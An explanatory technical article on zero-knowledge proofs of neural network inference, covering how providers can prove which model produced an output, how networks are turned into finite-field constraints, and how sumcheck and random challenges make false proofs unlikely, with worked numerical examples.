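# Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference: soundness, fragile circuits and reproducibility

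## What does a zero-knowledge proof of a neural network's output prove?

A zero-knowledge proof of inference is a cryptographic certificate that accompanies a neural network's output. Inference means running a trained network on a new input. The certificate lets whoever ran the network convince other people that the output follows from one particular network and one particular input, while keeping the network's weights, the numbers set by training, secret. Researchers usually call the field zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. Much of the interest in it arises because people now rent access to AI models on somebody else's computers and have to take the answers on trust.

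A company that pays for answers from Llama-3.1-405B, a language model with 405 billion weights, sees only the text the provider sends back. The provider could quietly pass the questions to the 70-billion-weight version, or run the large model with less precise, cheaper arithmetic, and keep the savings. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives this substitution as its example. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists other ways to save money, such as skipping layers, cutting off the earlier part of a long conversation, or replaying an old answer to a similar request. Song notes that the text does not reveal these shortcuts if the provider takes them on only a small share of requests.

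Some resellers do seem to substitute other models for the ones they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three "shadow APIs", third-party services that claim to pass requests on to official models, and found that 45.83% of fingerprint tests failed to confirm the model's identity. Customers can also run statistical tests, and *API-TAIL* (2026) describes one that needs only the returned texts. But honest providers may run the same model in somewhat different ways, and a test must distinguish those differences from cheating. The *API-TAIL* test tolerates a false-alarm rate of up to 10%, and its result applies only to the service as a whole. A proof of inference aims to verify each answer, with a far smaller chance of error.

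### The protocol

The party that runs the model and makes the proof is the *prover*. Here that is the provider. The party that checks the proof is the *verifier*, who may be the customer, an auditor or a piece of software. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, describe the usual arrangement for language models:

1. The provider publishes the architecture *A* (the number and width of the layers and how they connect) and a commitment *c* to the weights *W*.
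2. The customer sends an input *x*.
3. The provider runs the model and returns an output *y* together with a proof π.
4. The verifier runs a public checking procedure on *A*, *x*, *y*, *c* and π, which ends in "accept" or "reject".

A *commitment* is a short value that fixes hidden data. It must be binding, so the provider cannot swap in other weights later, and hiding, so nobody can work out the weights from it. Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, use a hash of the weights, a short value computed by a function for which finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible. Their proof covers both the hashing and the inference, which ties the weights used in the calculation to the published hash. The same method can hide the input, or both the input and the weights.

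Before the first request, someone must translate the network's architecture into a *proof circuit*, a system of equations over a finite field (a finite set of numbers with its own addition and multiplication). *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme in which a key-generation step then turns the circuit into two public keys, one for making proofs and one for checking them.

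Language models pose a small added difficulty because they normally pick each word partly by chance. Gong and colleagues assume that the provider has committed to a seed for the random choices, so the same weights, input and seed always give the same output. The proof can also come after the answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "predict, then prove" routine in which the customer gets the answer at once and the proof seconds or minutes later, or only on request.

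### The exact claim

What the verifier accepts in step 4 is the following claim:

> There exist weights *W* that open the commitment *c* and, under the public architecture *A*, map the input *x* to the output *y*.

Opening a commitment means producing the data that it fixes. The public part of the claim, here (*A*, *x*, *y*, *c*), is called the *statement*. The private values that make it true are called the *witness*. They include the weights, any other data needed to open the commitment, and usually the intermediate results of every layer.

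Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, illustrate the two terms with a welfare rule. An office grants a benefit to anyone who earns less than $30,000. The threshold and the answer "eligible" are public, and the applicant's income is the witness. A proof convinces the office that some income satisfies the rule without disclosing the figure. In symbols, the applicant shows that *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y* for some secret *w*, where *C* is the proof circuit, *x* the threshold and *y* the answer. For a neural network *C* is vastly larger, but the form of the claim is the same. (The example also shows how little such a claim contains. Unless something else ties *w* to the applicant's real income, any number below 30,000 will do. The commitment does this job for the weights of a network.)

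A proof system needs several properties to be useful here, including completeness and soundness. *Completeness* means that a proof of a true statement passes if the prover and verifier both follow the rules. *Soundness* means that a false statement passes only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries. Most systems are sound only against provers with realistic computing power, because a prover with unlimited power could break the commitment.

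Kang and colleagues ask for a somewhat stronger property, knowledge soundness, under which a prover who passes must know a suitable witness. Soundness alone would show only that weights fitting *c* and producing *y* exist. That is a weak claim, because a hash is much shorter than a set of weights, so a great many sets of weights share any given hash, even though nobody can find two of them. Knowledge soundness shows that the provider holds such weights, and if the provider can find only one set that opens *c*, those are the weights it committed to at the start.

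The remaining property, *zero knowledge*, protects the provider: the proof reveals nothing about the witness beyond the truth of the statement. Cryptographers make this precise with a simulator, a procedure that has only the public information and still produces proofs indistinguishable from real ones. If a simulator can do that, a real proof cannot carry anything further about the weights. (The simulator gets a power that no real prover has, such as choosing the verifier's questions in advance; otherwise anyone could use it to cheat.)

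A system can be sound without being zero-knowledge, as *Sable* (2026), a recent system for language models, is. Its proofs expose parts of the calculation, and a provider who used it to serve a closed model would end up publishing that model, so it suits models whose weights are already public. Zero knowledge does not hide everything either. The architecture is normally public, and so is the output, which carries some information about the model. Wang (2026) notes in *NanoZK* that his system hides the weights from the customer but not the customer's prompt from the provider, who has to read it to run the model.

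### Why checking costs less than repeating

The customer cannot repeat the calculation because the weights are secret. Even a verifier who had the weights would benefit from a *succinct* proof, which is much shorter than the computation it concerns and takes much less effort to check than the computation takes to run again.

In the family of systems that Scaramuzza and colleagues describe, the prover writes down every intermediate value of the calculation and finds polynomials that pass through them. The rules of the calculation, such as "this value is the product of those two", become equations between polynomials. The prover commits to the polynomials, and the verifier then asks for their values at a few randomly chosen points and checks the equations there.

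Checking a few points is enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. A single wrong value inside the network makes an equation between polynomials false, and a false equation fails at almost every point. Kang and colleagues use a field whose size is a 254-bit prime. In that field, a false equation between polynomials of degree one million would pass a check at one random point with a probability below 1 in 2^230. The verifier's work depends mainly on the number of points and on the commitments, and only weakly on the number of multiplications in the network.

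The prover has to run the inference and then do a lot of extra work to encode it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that making a proof with zkLLM for Llama-2-7B takes 388.3 seconds, while checking it takes 2.36 seconds.

### Inference, training and benchmark scores

A proof of inference takes the weights as given, so it does not show where they came from, what data they were trained on or whether the model is any good. Peng and colleagues therefore distinguish it from two other kinds of proof.

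A proof of training shows that a declared procedure, run on committed data, produced a given set of weights. It requires much more computation than a proof of inference because training is a very long series of steps, each starting from the result of the previous one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the research as still at the stage of formal definitions and prototypes. The survey credits Garg and colleagues with formulating the notion, and a later system, Kaizen, with making it more practical for deep networks.

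A proof of a benchmark score shows that a committed model reached a stated result on a stated set of test questions. It consists largely of proofs of inference. In the scheme of South and colleagues, the developer runs the private model on each test item and publishes the item, the output, a proof and the hash of the weights. Anyone can then add up the correct answers. To keep the individual outputs private, the developer can use a further proof that checks all the others and releases only the score. The hash makes the score useful in practice, because a customer who later receives an answer with a proof that carries the same hash knows that the model with the good score produced it. The score depends on the choice of test, and the proof does not rule out that the developer trained the model on the same questions.

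A system's name does not always indicate which of these the system proves. The full title of *zkLLMPoT* (2026) includes "Proof of Training", but its protocol certifies an evaluation of a committed model, and the auditor chooses the evaluation.

### Proposed uses

The most obvious use is in paid model services, for which Kang and colleagues designed a protocol. The customer and provider each place a deposit with an escrow service. The provider answers a batch of requests without proofs, and hashes of the inputs and answers are recorded. The customer may contest any answer until the batch closes. The provider must then prove the contested answers or lose its deposit. If the proofs are valid, the customer pays the cost of producing them. This spares the provider from proving every answer, but it assumes that both sides care more about money than about hurting each other.

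The same work contains a protocol for buyers who want to test a model before they pay for it. The provider commits to the weights and the buyer to a private test set, the buyer then reveals the test set, and the provider returns its answers with proofs. Another protocol is for courts and freedom-of-information requests. A judge might order an organisation to hand over every document that a classifier marks as relevant, and the organisation would prove that it ran the classifier on all the documents it had committed to. The organisation could still commit to the wrong documents, so Kang and colleagues suggest signatures from a trusted source or random spot checks, both of which lie outside the proof.

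South and colleagues intend these proofs for auditing private models, including models that outsiders cannot query, such as those that screen job applications or that police forces use internally. A proof could show how such a model performs on a test for racial bias without revealing its weights. Scaramuzza and colleagues apply the idea to regulation. Developers today largely report their own test results, and laws such as the EU AI Act call for evidence that others can check.

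The last group of uses involves blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together, and "smart contracts", which are programs on a blockchain that move money automatically once some condition holds. Every computer in such a network repeats every calculation, so running a large neural network there is impractical, but checking a short proof is feasible. Allen and colleagues give the example of a betting market that pays out only when it receives a proof that a committed classifier labelled the event "yes" or "no". They also report actual projects. The lending firm Qiro uses EZKL, a tool that turns ordinary models into proof circuits, to show investors that its credit scores came from the stated model. The company Modulus Labs built RockyBot, a trading bot with verifiable decisions. They think the technique makes most sense where a model's output controls something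 valuable and running the model again would cost too much. Most chatbot customers are not in that position, which may be one reason the early adopters come from finance.

### From image classifiers to language models

The survey by Peng and colleagues covers work from June 2017 onward. SafetyNets, which dates from that year, let a client check that an untrusted cloud had run a known network, but it did not hide the weights or the inputs. Systems for convolutional networks, the standard type for images, followed: vCNN in 2020, ZEN and zkCNN in 2021, and pvCNN in 2022. They handled small test datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

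Kang and colleagues then produced the first such proof for a network that classifies full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They used a general-purpose proof system, Halo2, and focused on translating the network well, whereas several earlier teams had designed proof methods around the operations of neural networks. Compilers such as ZKML and EZKL extended this approach and let developers convert models from common machine-learning software without writing the equations by hand.

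Language models added new operations to prove, most importantly attention, in which a model weighs the words of a text against one another. zkLLM (2024) introduced a dedicated proof for attention and kept the model's weights private, and zkGPT (2025) reduced the number of equations that a GPT-style model needs. DeepProve built on techniques from both. Jolt Atlas adapted a method for proving ordinary computer programs to the array operations of neural networks. The 2026 systems have different aims. *NanoZK* proves a model layer by layer, *Sable* does not yet provide secrecy, and *FlashProve-Next* tries to prove claims about the model as the provider actually serves it, whereas most earlier systems prove a version that uses whole numbers. Allen and colleagues still class even the more practical language-model systems they cover as early-stage infrastructure.

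### Where trust can fail

All these systems rely on the prover not being able to predict the random values, or *challenges*, at which the verifier tests the polynomials. A prover who knew them in advance could prepare false values that fit at those points. In most systems, the prover computes the challenges itself by hashing the messages so far, so the verifier doesn't have to take part live. This step, known as the Fiat-Shamir transform, makes soundness more delicate, because it then depends on how many challenges there are and exactly what goes into the hash.

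The second danger is an error in the equations, or *constraints*. The checking procedure tests only whether some set of values satisfies the proof circuit, not whether those values came from running the neural network. If a programmer forgets the constraint that keeps a rounding remainder within its proper range, a prover may be able to choose a remainder outside that range and obtain a false output. The proof would still be valid because the values satisfy every constraint that is present.

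Even with sound challenges and complete constraints, a proof may not establish what the user cares about. The customer in the opening example wants to know that Llama-3.1-405B answered, but the proof only ties the answer to a declared architecture and whatever weights the provider chose to commit to. Gong and colleagues show that a provider can fill a large declared architecture with weights that make it behave like a much smaller model, then serve the small model at a fraction of the cost with proofs that verify.

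## How is a neural network turned into equations that can be proved?

A neural network normally computes with floating-point numbers, the approximate decimals that processors and graphics cards handle quickly, while a proof system computes in a finite field, where every result is exact. To prove an inference, a developer or a compiler must first rebuild the network using whole numbers and write equations that those numbers satisfy only if they come from a correct run. Additions and multiplications are easy to translate, but rounding, comparisons and functions such as the exponential need additional techniques. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) count non-linear functions and real-number arithmetic among the main difficulties in proving language models in *OpenLLM*.

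### Arithmetic in a finite field

At each random point, the verifier accepts only if two values are exactly equal. Floating-point arithmetic works badly for this test because a computer rounds after each operation, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). The verifier would have to tolerate small differences, and a cheating prover could exploit that tolerance. In a finite field, the ordinary laws of algebra hold exactly, and every number except zero has an inverse.

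The simplest finite field consists of the whole numbers from 0 to *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime. To add or multiply, one calculates as usual and keeps the remainder after division by *p*. If *p* = 101, −4 becomes 97, because 97 + 4 = 101, which leaves a remainder of 0. By convention, the upper half of the field represents negative numbers, so the 101 elements represent the integers from −50 to 50. Multiplying 97 by 10 gives 970, which leaves a remainder of 61, and 61 represents −40, the correct answer to −4 × 10.

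The convention fails once a result leaves that interval. The product of −4 and 30 should be −120, but the field gives 82, which stands for −19. This is called wraparound, and it happens without producing an error. Real systems use far larger fields, such as the one with about 2^254 elements in *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024). That leaves a lot of room, but the designer must still make sure every intermediate value stays within bounds.

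A field also has no useful notion of "less than", and its division doesn't round. Dividing 72 by 16 gives the element that equals 72 when multiplied by 16, which is usually an enormous number with no visible relation to 4.5.

### One neuron, step by step

In *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe *quantisation*, the usual way to replace real numbers with integers. One multiplies each real number by a chosen scale 2^*s* and rounds down. At scale 16, a neuron's weights of 0.5 and −0.25 become 8 and −4. Its inputs of 1.5 and 1.9 become 24 and 30, since 1.9 × 16 = 30.4.

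The neuron multiplies each input by its weight and adds the products:

> 8 × 24 + (−4) × 30 = 192 − 120 = 72

Both factors in each product have a scale of 16, so the sum has a scale of 256, and 72 stands for 72/256 = 0.28125. Without correction, the scale would grow with every layer until the values wrapped around. The prover therefore divides the sum by 16 and discards the remainder, a step called *rescaling*. Since 72 = 4 × 16 + 8, the output is 4, which stands for 4/16 = 0.25, while the exact answer is 0.275. A larger scale reduces this error. A later section covers how much accuracy real systems lose.

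Call the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, the sum *v*, the quotient *q* and the remainder *r*. The proof circuit then contains these constraints:

> *v* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂
>
> *v* = 16*q* + *r*
>
> 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 15
>
> −128 ≤ *q* ≤ 127

The prover works out *q* and *r* by ordinary division and supplies them as part of the witness, and the circuit only checks them. The two inequalities are *range checks*. They are indispensable, because in a field the equation *v* = 16*q* + *r* has a solution *q* for any *r* at all. (The interval for *q* is the designer's choice; this one allows outputs from −8 to just under 8.)

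The circuit consists of equations between field elements, so it has to express an inequality as equations too. *JSTprove* (Gold, Freiberg and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for proving small image networks, does this with binary digits. The prover supplies four values *b*₀ to *b*₃, and the circuit requires *b*(*b* − 1) = 0 for each of them, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. It also requires *r* = *b*₀ + 2*b*₁ + 4*b*₂ + 8*b*₃, so *r* cannot be above 15. For the remainder 8, *b*₃ is 1 and the others are 0.

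The quotient can be negative, so Gold and colleagues shift it first. For a sum of −72, the prover adds 16 × 128 = 2,048 to get 1,976, which is 123 × 16 + 8. Subtracting 128 from 123 gives a quotient of −5, which is −4.5 rounded down. The shifted quotient lies between 0 and 255, so eight binary digits are enough to check it.

A circuit designer also has to decide when to rescale and how to round. Gold and colleagues rescale each product before adding. In the example, 192 becomes 12 and −120 becomes −8, so the total is again 4. But a neuron with 1,000 inputs would need 1,000 sets of range checks instead of one. They call their design sound but heavy in constraints and present it as a baseline. zkLLM rounds to the nearest integer and allows remainders from −8 to 7 at this scale. Its circuit would decompose 72 as 5 × 16 − 8 and output 5, which stands for 0.3125. Two correct circuits for the same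 neuron can prove different outputs, so the verifier needs to know the rounding rule as well as the architecture.

### R1CS and PLONKish constraints

Proof systems accept equations only in particular formats, and Xue and colleagues describe the two that dominate practice. In a *rank-1 constraint system*, or R1CS, every constraint has the form

> (sum of multiples of variables) × (sum of multiples of variables) = (sum of multiples of variables)

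so each constraint can hold one multiplication. The neuron needs one constraint for *w*₁*x*₁ = *u*, where *u* is an extra variable, and one for *w*₂*x*₂ = *v* − *u*. A third covers the rescaling equation. Checking *r* takes four constraints for the binary digits and one for their sum, and checking *q* takes eight and one. That makes 17 constraints, of which two do the multiplying.

Both multiplications count because the weights are private variables. If the weights were constants written into the circuit, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ would be a plain sum of multiples and add no constraints. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool Bionetta does this. R1CS is the native format of the proof system Groth16 and of Circom, a language for writing circuits.

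The *PLONKish* format, which Halo2 uses, arranges the variables in a table. Some columns are private and hold the witness. Others are public and hold constants, including selectors that switch a constraint on or off in each row. The neuron fits into three rows:

| Row | Selector | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | multiply and add | 0 | 8 | 24 | 192 |
| 2 | multiply and add | 192 | −4 | 30 | 72 |
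| 3 | rescale | 72 | 4 | 8 | |

A *gate* is a polynomial equation that must hold in every row where its selector is on. Here the multiply-and-add gate requires *d* = *a* + *bc*, and the rescale gate requires *a* = 16*b* + *c*. A *copy constraint* forces two cells to be equal. One links the two cells that hold 192, and another links the two that hold 72. A *lookup* requires a value to appear in a fixed table. One lookup in a table of the numbers 0 to 15 replaces the five constraints on the remainder.

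### ReLU and GELU

After the weighted sum, a neuron usually applies an *activation function*, without which a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. The most common in image networks is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative numbers into 0. Gold and colleagues express *y* = ReLU(*x*) with the constraints *y* ≥ 0, *y* − *x* ≥ 0 and *y*(*y* − *x*) = 0. The equation forces *y* to be either 0 or *x*, and the range checks ensure that it is the larger of the two. A circuit that has just rescaled a value can apply ReLU with less computation, because the top binary digit of the shifted quotient already gives the sign. For example, the neuron's output of 4 is shifted to 4 + 128 = 132, which is 10000100 in binary, and the leading 1 means that the output is not negative.

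Language models often use smoother functions such as GELU, which multiplies *x* by the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. No short polynomial equation expresses this exactly, so the designer computes a table of every input-output pair in advance, and the circuit requires (*x*, *y*) to be in the table. At scale 16, the input 1 is stored as 16 and GELU(1) ≈ 0.841 is rounded to 13, so the table contains the pair (16, 13). The same method works for ReLU, the sigmoid or any other function of one number.

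The size of the table limits the method. A table covering inputs between −8 and 8 needs 256 entries at scale 16 but more than a million at scale 65,536. An input outside the table has no matching entry, so a lookup also checks that its input is in range.

### Compilers: ezkl and zkml

General compilers read a trained model and build a circuit by replacing each operation with a *gadget*, a reusable group of constraints that implements it. Xue and colleagues compare two such compilers, ezkl and zkml (also written EZKL and ZKML). The first reads ONNX, an open file format that most machine-learning software can export. The second reads TFLite, the compact format of Google's TensorFlow. Both produce PLONKish circuits because lookups can implement activation functions with few constraints.

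In an ezkl circuit, all range checks go through a single shared component. Rescaling splits a value into a sign and digits in base 16,384. For example, −20,000 becomes −1 × (1 × 16,384 + 3,616), and the shared component checks that 1 and 3,616 are valid digits. An activation that follows can look up the value in its table directly, because the digits have already limited the value's size.

Every gadget in a zkml circuit includes its own checks. Rescaling uses a single division gadget, without digits, which has its own lookup for the remainder. If the result goes into a ReLU, one lookup checks that it lies within the ReLU table's input range, and another applies the function. The next layer has its own checks too. Each gadget is therefore safe wherever the compiler puts it, but many checks in a finished circuit enforce bounds that neighbouring gadgets already guarantee. A later section explains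 how a tool can safely remove some of them.

A circuit with more constraints can take less time to prove. For LeNet-5, an early network for reading handwritten digits, Xue and colleagues counted 2.2 million constraints with ezkl and 338,100 with zkml, but the ezkl circuit took 298 seconds of processor time to prove and the zkml circuit took 994. Part of the reason is that a Halo2 prover commits to one polynomial for each private column and several more for each distinct lookup, so using the same lookup a thousand times takes far less work than creating a thousand separate ones. The two compilers also lay out their circuits differently in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing lookups.

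The number of weights is also a poor predictor of how many constraints a network needs or how long it takes to prove. Gold and colleagues compared a network with 1.6 million weights and one convolutional layer to a network with 0.4 million weights and two convolutional layers. The smaller network needed more constraints, 5.4 million against 4.3 million, and took slightly longer to prove. A convolution applies the same few weights at many places in an image, and the circuit needs constraints for every application.

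### Matrix multiplication by sumcheck

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which consists of many weighted sums like the neuron's. A second family of systems uses *sumcheck*, a protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point, so these systems don't need a constraint for each product.

The neuron is small enough to show how. First turn each list of numbers into a polynomial that returns the first entry at *t* = 0 and the second at *t* = 1. The weights 8 and −4 become *w*(*t*) = 8 − 12*t*, and the inputs 24 and 30 become *x*(*t*) = 24 + 6*t*. The prover claims that *w*(0)*x*(0) + *w*(1)*x*(1) = 72 and sends the product polynomial

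> *g*(*t*) = 192 − 240*t* − 72*t*²

The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 192 − 120 = 72. It then picks a random *t*, say 5, and calculates *g*(5) = −2,808. Finally, it obtains *w*(5) = −52 and *x*(5) = 54 and confirms that their product is also −2,808. The prover supplies *w*(5) with a proof that the value fits the committed weights. A prover who claimed the sum was 73 would have to send a different polynomial, which could agree with the true product at no more than two values of *t*. In a large field, the verifier is very unlikely to pick one of them. The next section calculates the probability.

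A longer list needs a polynomial with more variables, one for each binary digit of the position in the list. A neuron with 4,096 inputs needs 12 variables, so the protocol runs for 12 rounds. Each round fixes one variable at a random value, which halves the number of terms in the sum.

For a whole matrix product *C* = *AB*, Sun and colleagues turn the three matrices into polynomials in the same way. The verifier picks a random point (*u*, *v*), and both sides run sumcheck on

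> *C*(*u*, *v*) = Σᵢ *A*(*u*, *i*) *B*(*i*, *v*)

One sumcheck thus covers all entries of *C* at once, and proving the product can take less work than computing it. If *A* has *m* rows and *n* columns and *B* has *p* columns, the prover's extra work grows with *mn* + *np*, while ordinary matrix multiplication takes *mnp* multiplications. For two square matrices with 4,096 rows, these are about 34 million and 69 billion.

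GKR, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, extends this idea to a complete layered circuit. It starts with a claim about the final output. Sumcheck turns that claim into one about the previous layer, and the process repeats until only claims about the input and the weights remain. The verifier can evaluate a public input itself and checks the weights against the commitment. The prover does not have to commit to the result of every intermediate addition and multiplication.

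zkCNN used GKR with a special protocol for convolutions. zkLLM also works backwards from the output, with the dedicated sumcheck for matrix products. Benno and colleagues argue that this specialisation matters, since generic GKR adds at least a constant factor to the prover's work on matrix multiplication. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, likewise use separate methods for the linear and non-linear layers. They add "constraint fusion" to make the non-linear layers cheaper and "circuit squeeze" to let more of the proving run in parallel.

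### Lookups for whole arrays: tlookup

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, so earlier systems of this kind had to break values into binary digits to prove anything else. zkLLM replaces most of that with *tlookup*, a method for showing that every entry of a large secret array *S* appears in a public table *T*. It relies on an identity between sums of fractions. All the entries of *S* appear in *T* exactly when there are numbers *mⱼ* for which

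> Σᵢ 1/(*X* + *Sᵢ*) = Σⱼ *mⱼ*/(*X* + *Tⱼ*)

holds as an equation in *X*. An honest prover takes *mⱼ* to be the number of times that *Tⱼ* occurs in *S*.

Suppose the remainders 8, 3 and 8 must lie in the table 0 to 15. The left side is 2/(*X* + 8) + 1/(*X* + 3), and the right side matches it if the count is 2 for 8, 1 for 3 and 0 for every other entry. If one remainder were 20, the left side would contain 1/(*X* + 20), and no choice of counts could produce that term on the right.

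The prover first commits to *S* and the counts. The verifier then sends a random number β to use in place of *X*. Because the prover committed before seeing β, it cannot choose false values to fit β. The prover next commits to all the fractions 1/(β + *Sᵢ*) and 1/(β + *Tⱼ*), and a sumcheck confirms that each fraction is correct and that the two sides are equal. The fractions don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can compute them in parallel.

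To prove *y* = *f*(*x*) for a function such as ReLU, the verifier sends a second random number α, and the prover shows that *x* + α*y* appears in a table of these sums for all valid pairs. zkLLM combines this step with rescaling. A single table for both would need one row for every possible value before rescaling, or about 4.3 billion rows if the quotient and the remainder can each take 65,536 values. Separate tables for the quotient and the remainder need 131,072 rows in total.

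### Softmax, attention and normalisation

To weigh the words of a text against one another, attention starts from three lists of numbers for every word, called a query, a key and a value. Comparing a word's query with all the keys gives a row of scores, and the *softmax* function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

> softmax(*z*)ᵢ = exp(*zᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*)

The word's output is then the weighted average of the values. Each weight depends on all the scores in its row, so a table would need an entry for every possible row, which is infeasible.

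Sun and colleagues solve this with a method they call *zkAttn*. Leaving aside the scale factors, it works as follows for a row with the scores 2 and 1:

1. The prover multiplies the queries by the keys to get the scores and proves the product by sumcheck.
2. The prover subtracts a number from every score in the row so that the exponentials add up to 1. Softmax does not change when all scores move by the same amount. The right number here is ln(exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 2.313. The scores become −0.313 and −1.313, and their exponentials are 0.731 and 0.269, which are the softmax weights.
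3. The prover splits each shifted score into digits and looks up the exponential of each digit separately. For example, exp(−1.3) = exp(−1) × exp(−0.3), so one table with ten entries for the units and another with ten for the tenths do the work of a single table with a hundred. The circuit checks the split, the lookups and the final multiplication.
4. The circuit checks that the weights in each row add up to 1 within a small tolerance.
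5. The prover multiplies the weights by the values and proves this product by sumcheck too.

No constraint checks the logarithm in step 2, but the check in step 4 makes up for this. A larger shift makes every exponential smaller, so only one shift gives a total of exactly 1. The check needs a tolerance because the prover rounds both the shift and the table entries.

Sun and colleagues used five digits in their experiments, each with a table of 65,536 entries. A single table for the same range would need 2^80 entries. The three lowest digits contribute so little that their exponentials are almost exactly 1, so the circuit uses 1 for each exponential and checks only that the digits are valid. The method can also use 0 when the highest digits are large enough to make the exponential almost 0. These shortcuts and the rounding gave a total error of about 0.01 in the output, which Sun and colleagues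 compare with the rounding error of the 16-bit arithmetic that models often use.

The same method works for activations built on the sigmoid function, because the sigmoid of *z* is the first entry of softmax(*z*, 0). zkLLM approximates GELU(*z*) as *z* × sigmoid(1.702*z*) and handles SwiGLU, another common activation, similarly.

*Layer normalisation* keeps the numbers inside a language model at a steady size. It subtracts the average from the values and divides by the square root of the variance plus a small constant. The average and variance can be computed with only sums and products, but the square root and division require lookup tables. zkLLM uses two successive lookups, the first to scale the number down so that it fits a table of reasonable size and the second to find the inverse square root.

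### Jolt Atlas: lookups first

Jolt Atlas, by Benno and colleagues, relies mainly on lookups. It is based on Jolt, a *zkVM*, which is a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs on a virtual processor. Jolt checks most processor instructions by looking up their results in tables. Proving a neural network this way would require breaking each operation into many instructions and tracking the processor's registers and memory. Jolt Atlas instead applies lookups directly to the operations in an ONNX file. It uses sumcheck to show that the lookups are correct, that each operation reads what an earlier one wrote, and that the operations match the committed model.

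A table for all pairs of 64-bit inputs would have 2^128 entries, so Jolt Atlas never builds one. It uses the fact that many functions split into functions of shorter pieces. A 16-bit number *x* consists of a high half and a low half, each with 8 bits, and *x* = 256 × high + low. If *b* is the sign bit, which is 1 for negative numbers, then

> ReLU(*x*) = (1 − *b*) × 256 × high + (1 − *b*) × low

The sign bit belongs to the high half, so each factor depends on only one half. Tables with 256 entries each can therefore replace a single table with 65,536 entries.

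For tanh and for erf, from which GELU is built, Jolt Atlas shrinks the table more crudely, dividing the input by 4 before the lookup without correcting the output. This can change the result considerably. For example, erf(3) is almost exactly 1, while erf(0.75) is about 0.71. Benno and colleagues report output differences of up to 55 units on a scale of 128, which is up to 0.43 if 128 units represent 1, in functions whose values run from −1 to 1. They call the error insignificant in practice because these functions are flat over most of their range, but the division can move an input out of the flat part. The proof certifies the altered function, so a model that depends on the original needs a separate test of how the change affects its answers.

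## How many random challenges make a false proof unlikely enough?

A verifier who tests equations at random points accepts a false statement if the false values happen to satisfy the equations at those points. The probability of this depends on the size of the field, the degree of the polynomials and the number of challenges. This probability is easiest to calculate for a matrix product that the verifier tests with a single random vector.

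### Freivalds' check

Suppose a prover claims that *C* = *AB*, where all three matrices have 4,096 rows and columns. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to test such a claim without repeating the multiplication. The verifier picks a random vector *r* and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes three matrix-vector products, or about 50 million multiplications of single numbers instead of 69 billion.

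A correct product always passes. To see how often a wrong one does, let *D* = *C* − *AB* be the matrix of errors. The wrong product passes only if *Dr* = 0. Some row of *D* contains a nonzero entry, say *dⱼ*, and for that row the condition is

> *d*₁*r*₁ + *d*₂*r*₂ + … + *dₙrₙ* = 0

Because *dⱼ* has an inverse in the field, exactly one value of *rⱼ* solves this equation for any given values of the other entries of *r*. If the verifier draws the entries of *r* from a field with |F| elements, the wrong product therefore passes with probability at most 1/|F|.

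For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). If the prover claims 51 instead of 50, the two sides of the test differ by *r*₂, so the verifier misses the error only if *r*₂ = 0, which has probability 1/101 in the field with 101 elements. Falsifying more entries doesn't help the prover. If the prover also changes 43 to 44, the difference becomes *r*₁ + *r*₂, which for each *r*₁ is still 0 for only one value of *r*₂.

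In Freivalds' check, a second random vector lowers the probability of accepting a wrong matrix product to 1/|F|². But the verifier needs all three matrices, and the customer of a closed model does not have the weights. With sumcheck, the verifier needs only one value of the polynomial that encodes each matrix.

### Sumcheck, round by round

The neuron in the previous section had two inputs and needed one round. With four inputs, there are two rounds. Take the weights 1, 2, 3, 4 and the inputs 2, 1, 3, 2, and number the positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary. The polynomials *w*(*s*, *t*) = 1 + 2*s* + *t* and *x*(*s*, *t*) = 2 + *s* − *t* return these values when *s* and *t* are the two binary digits. The true weighted sum is 2 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 21. In the field with 101 elements, an honest run looks like this:

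1. The prover adds up the terms for *t* = 0 and *t* = 1 but leaves *s* open, and sends *g*₁(*s*) = 4 + 9*s* + 4*s*².
2. The verifier checks that *g*₁(0) + *g*₁(1) = 4 + 17 = 21. It picks a random challenge, say *s* = 5, and calculates *g*₁(5) = 149, which is 48 in this field. The new claim is that the two terms with *s* = 5 add up to 48.
3. The prover sends *g*₂(*t*) = *w*(5, *t*)*x*(5, *t*) = 77 − 4*t* − *t*².
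4. The verifier checks that *g*₂(0) + *g*₂(1) = 77 + 72 = 149, which is again 48. It picks *t* = 3 and calculates *g*₂(3) = 56.
5. The verifier obtains *w*(5, 3) = 14 and *x*(5, 3) = 4 and confirms that their product is 56.

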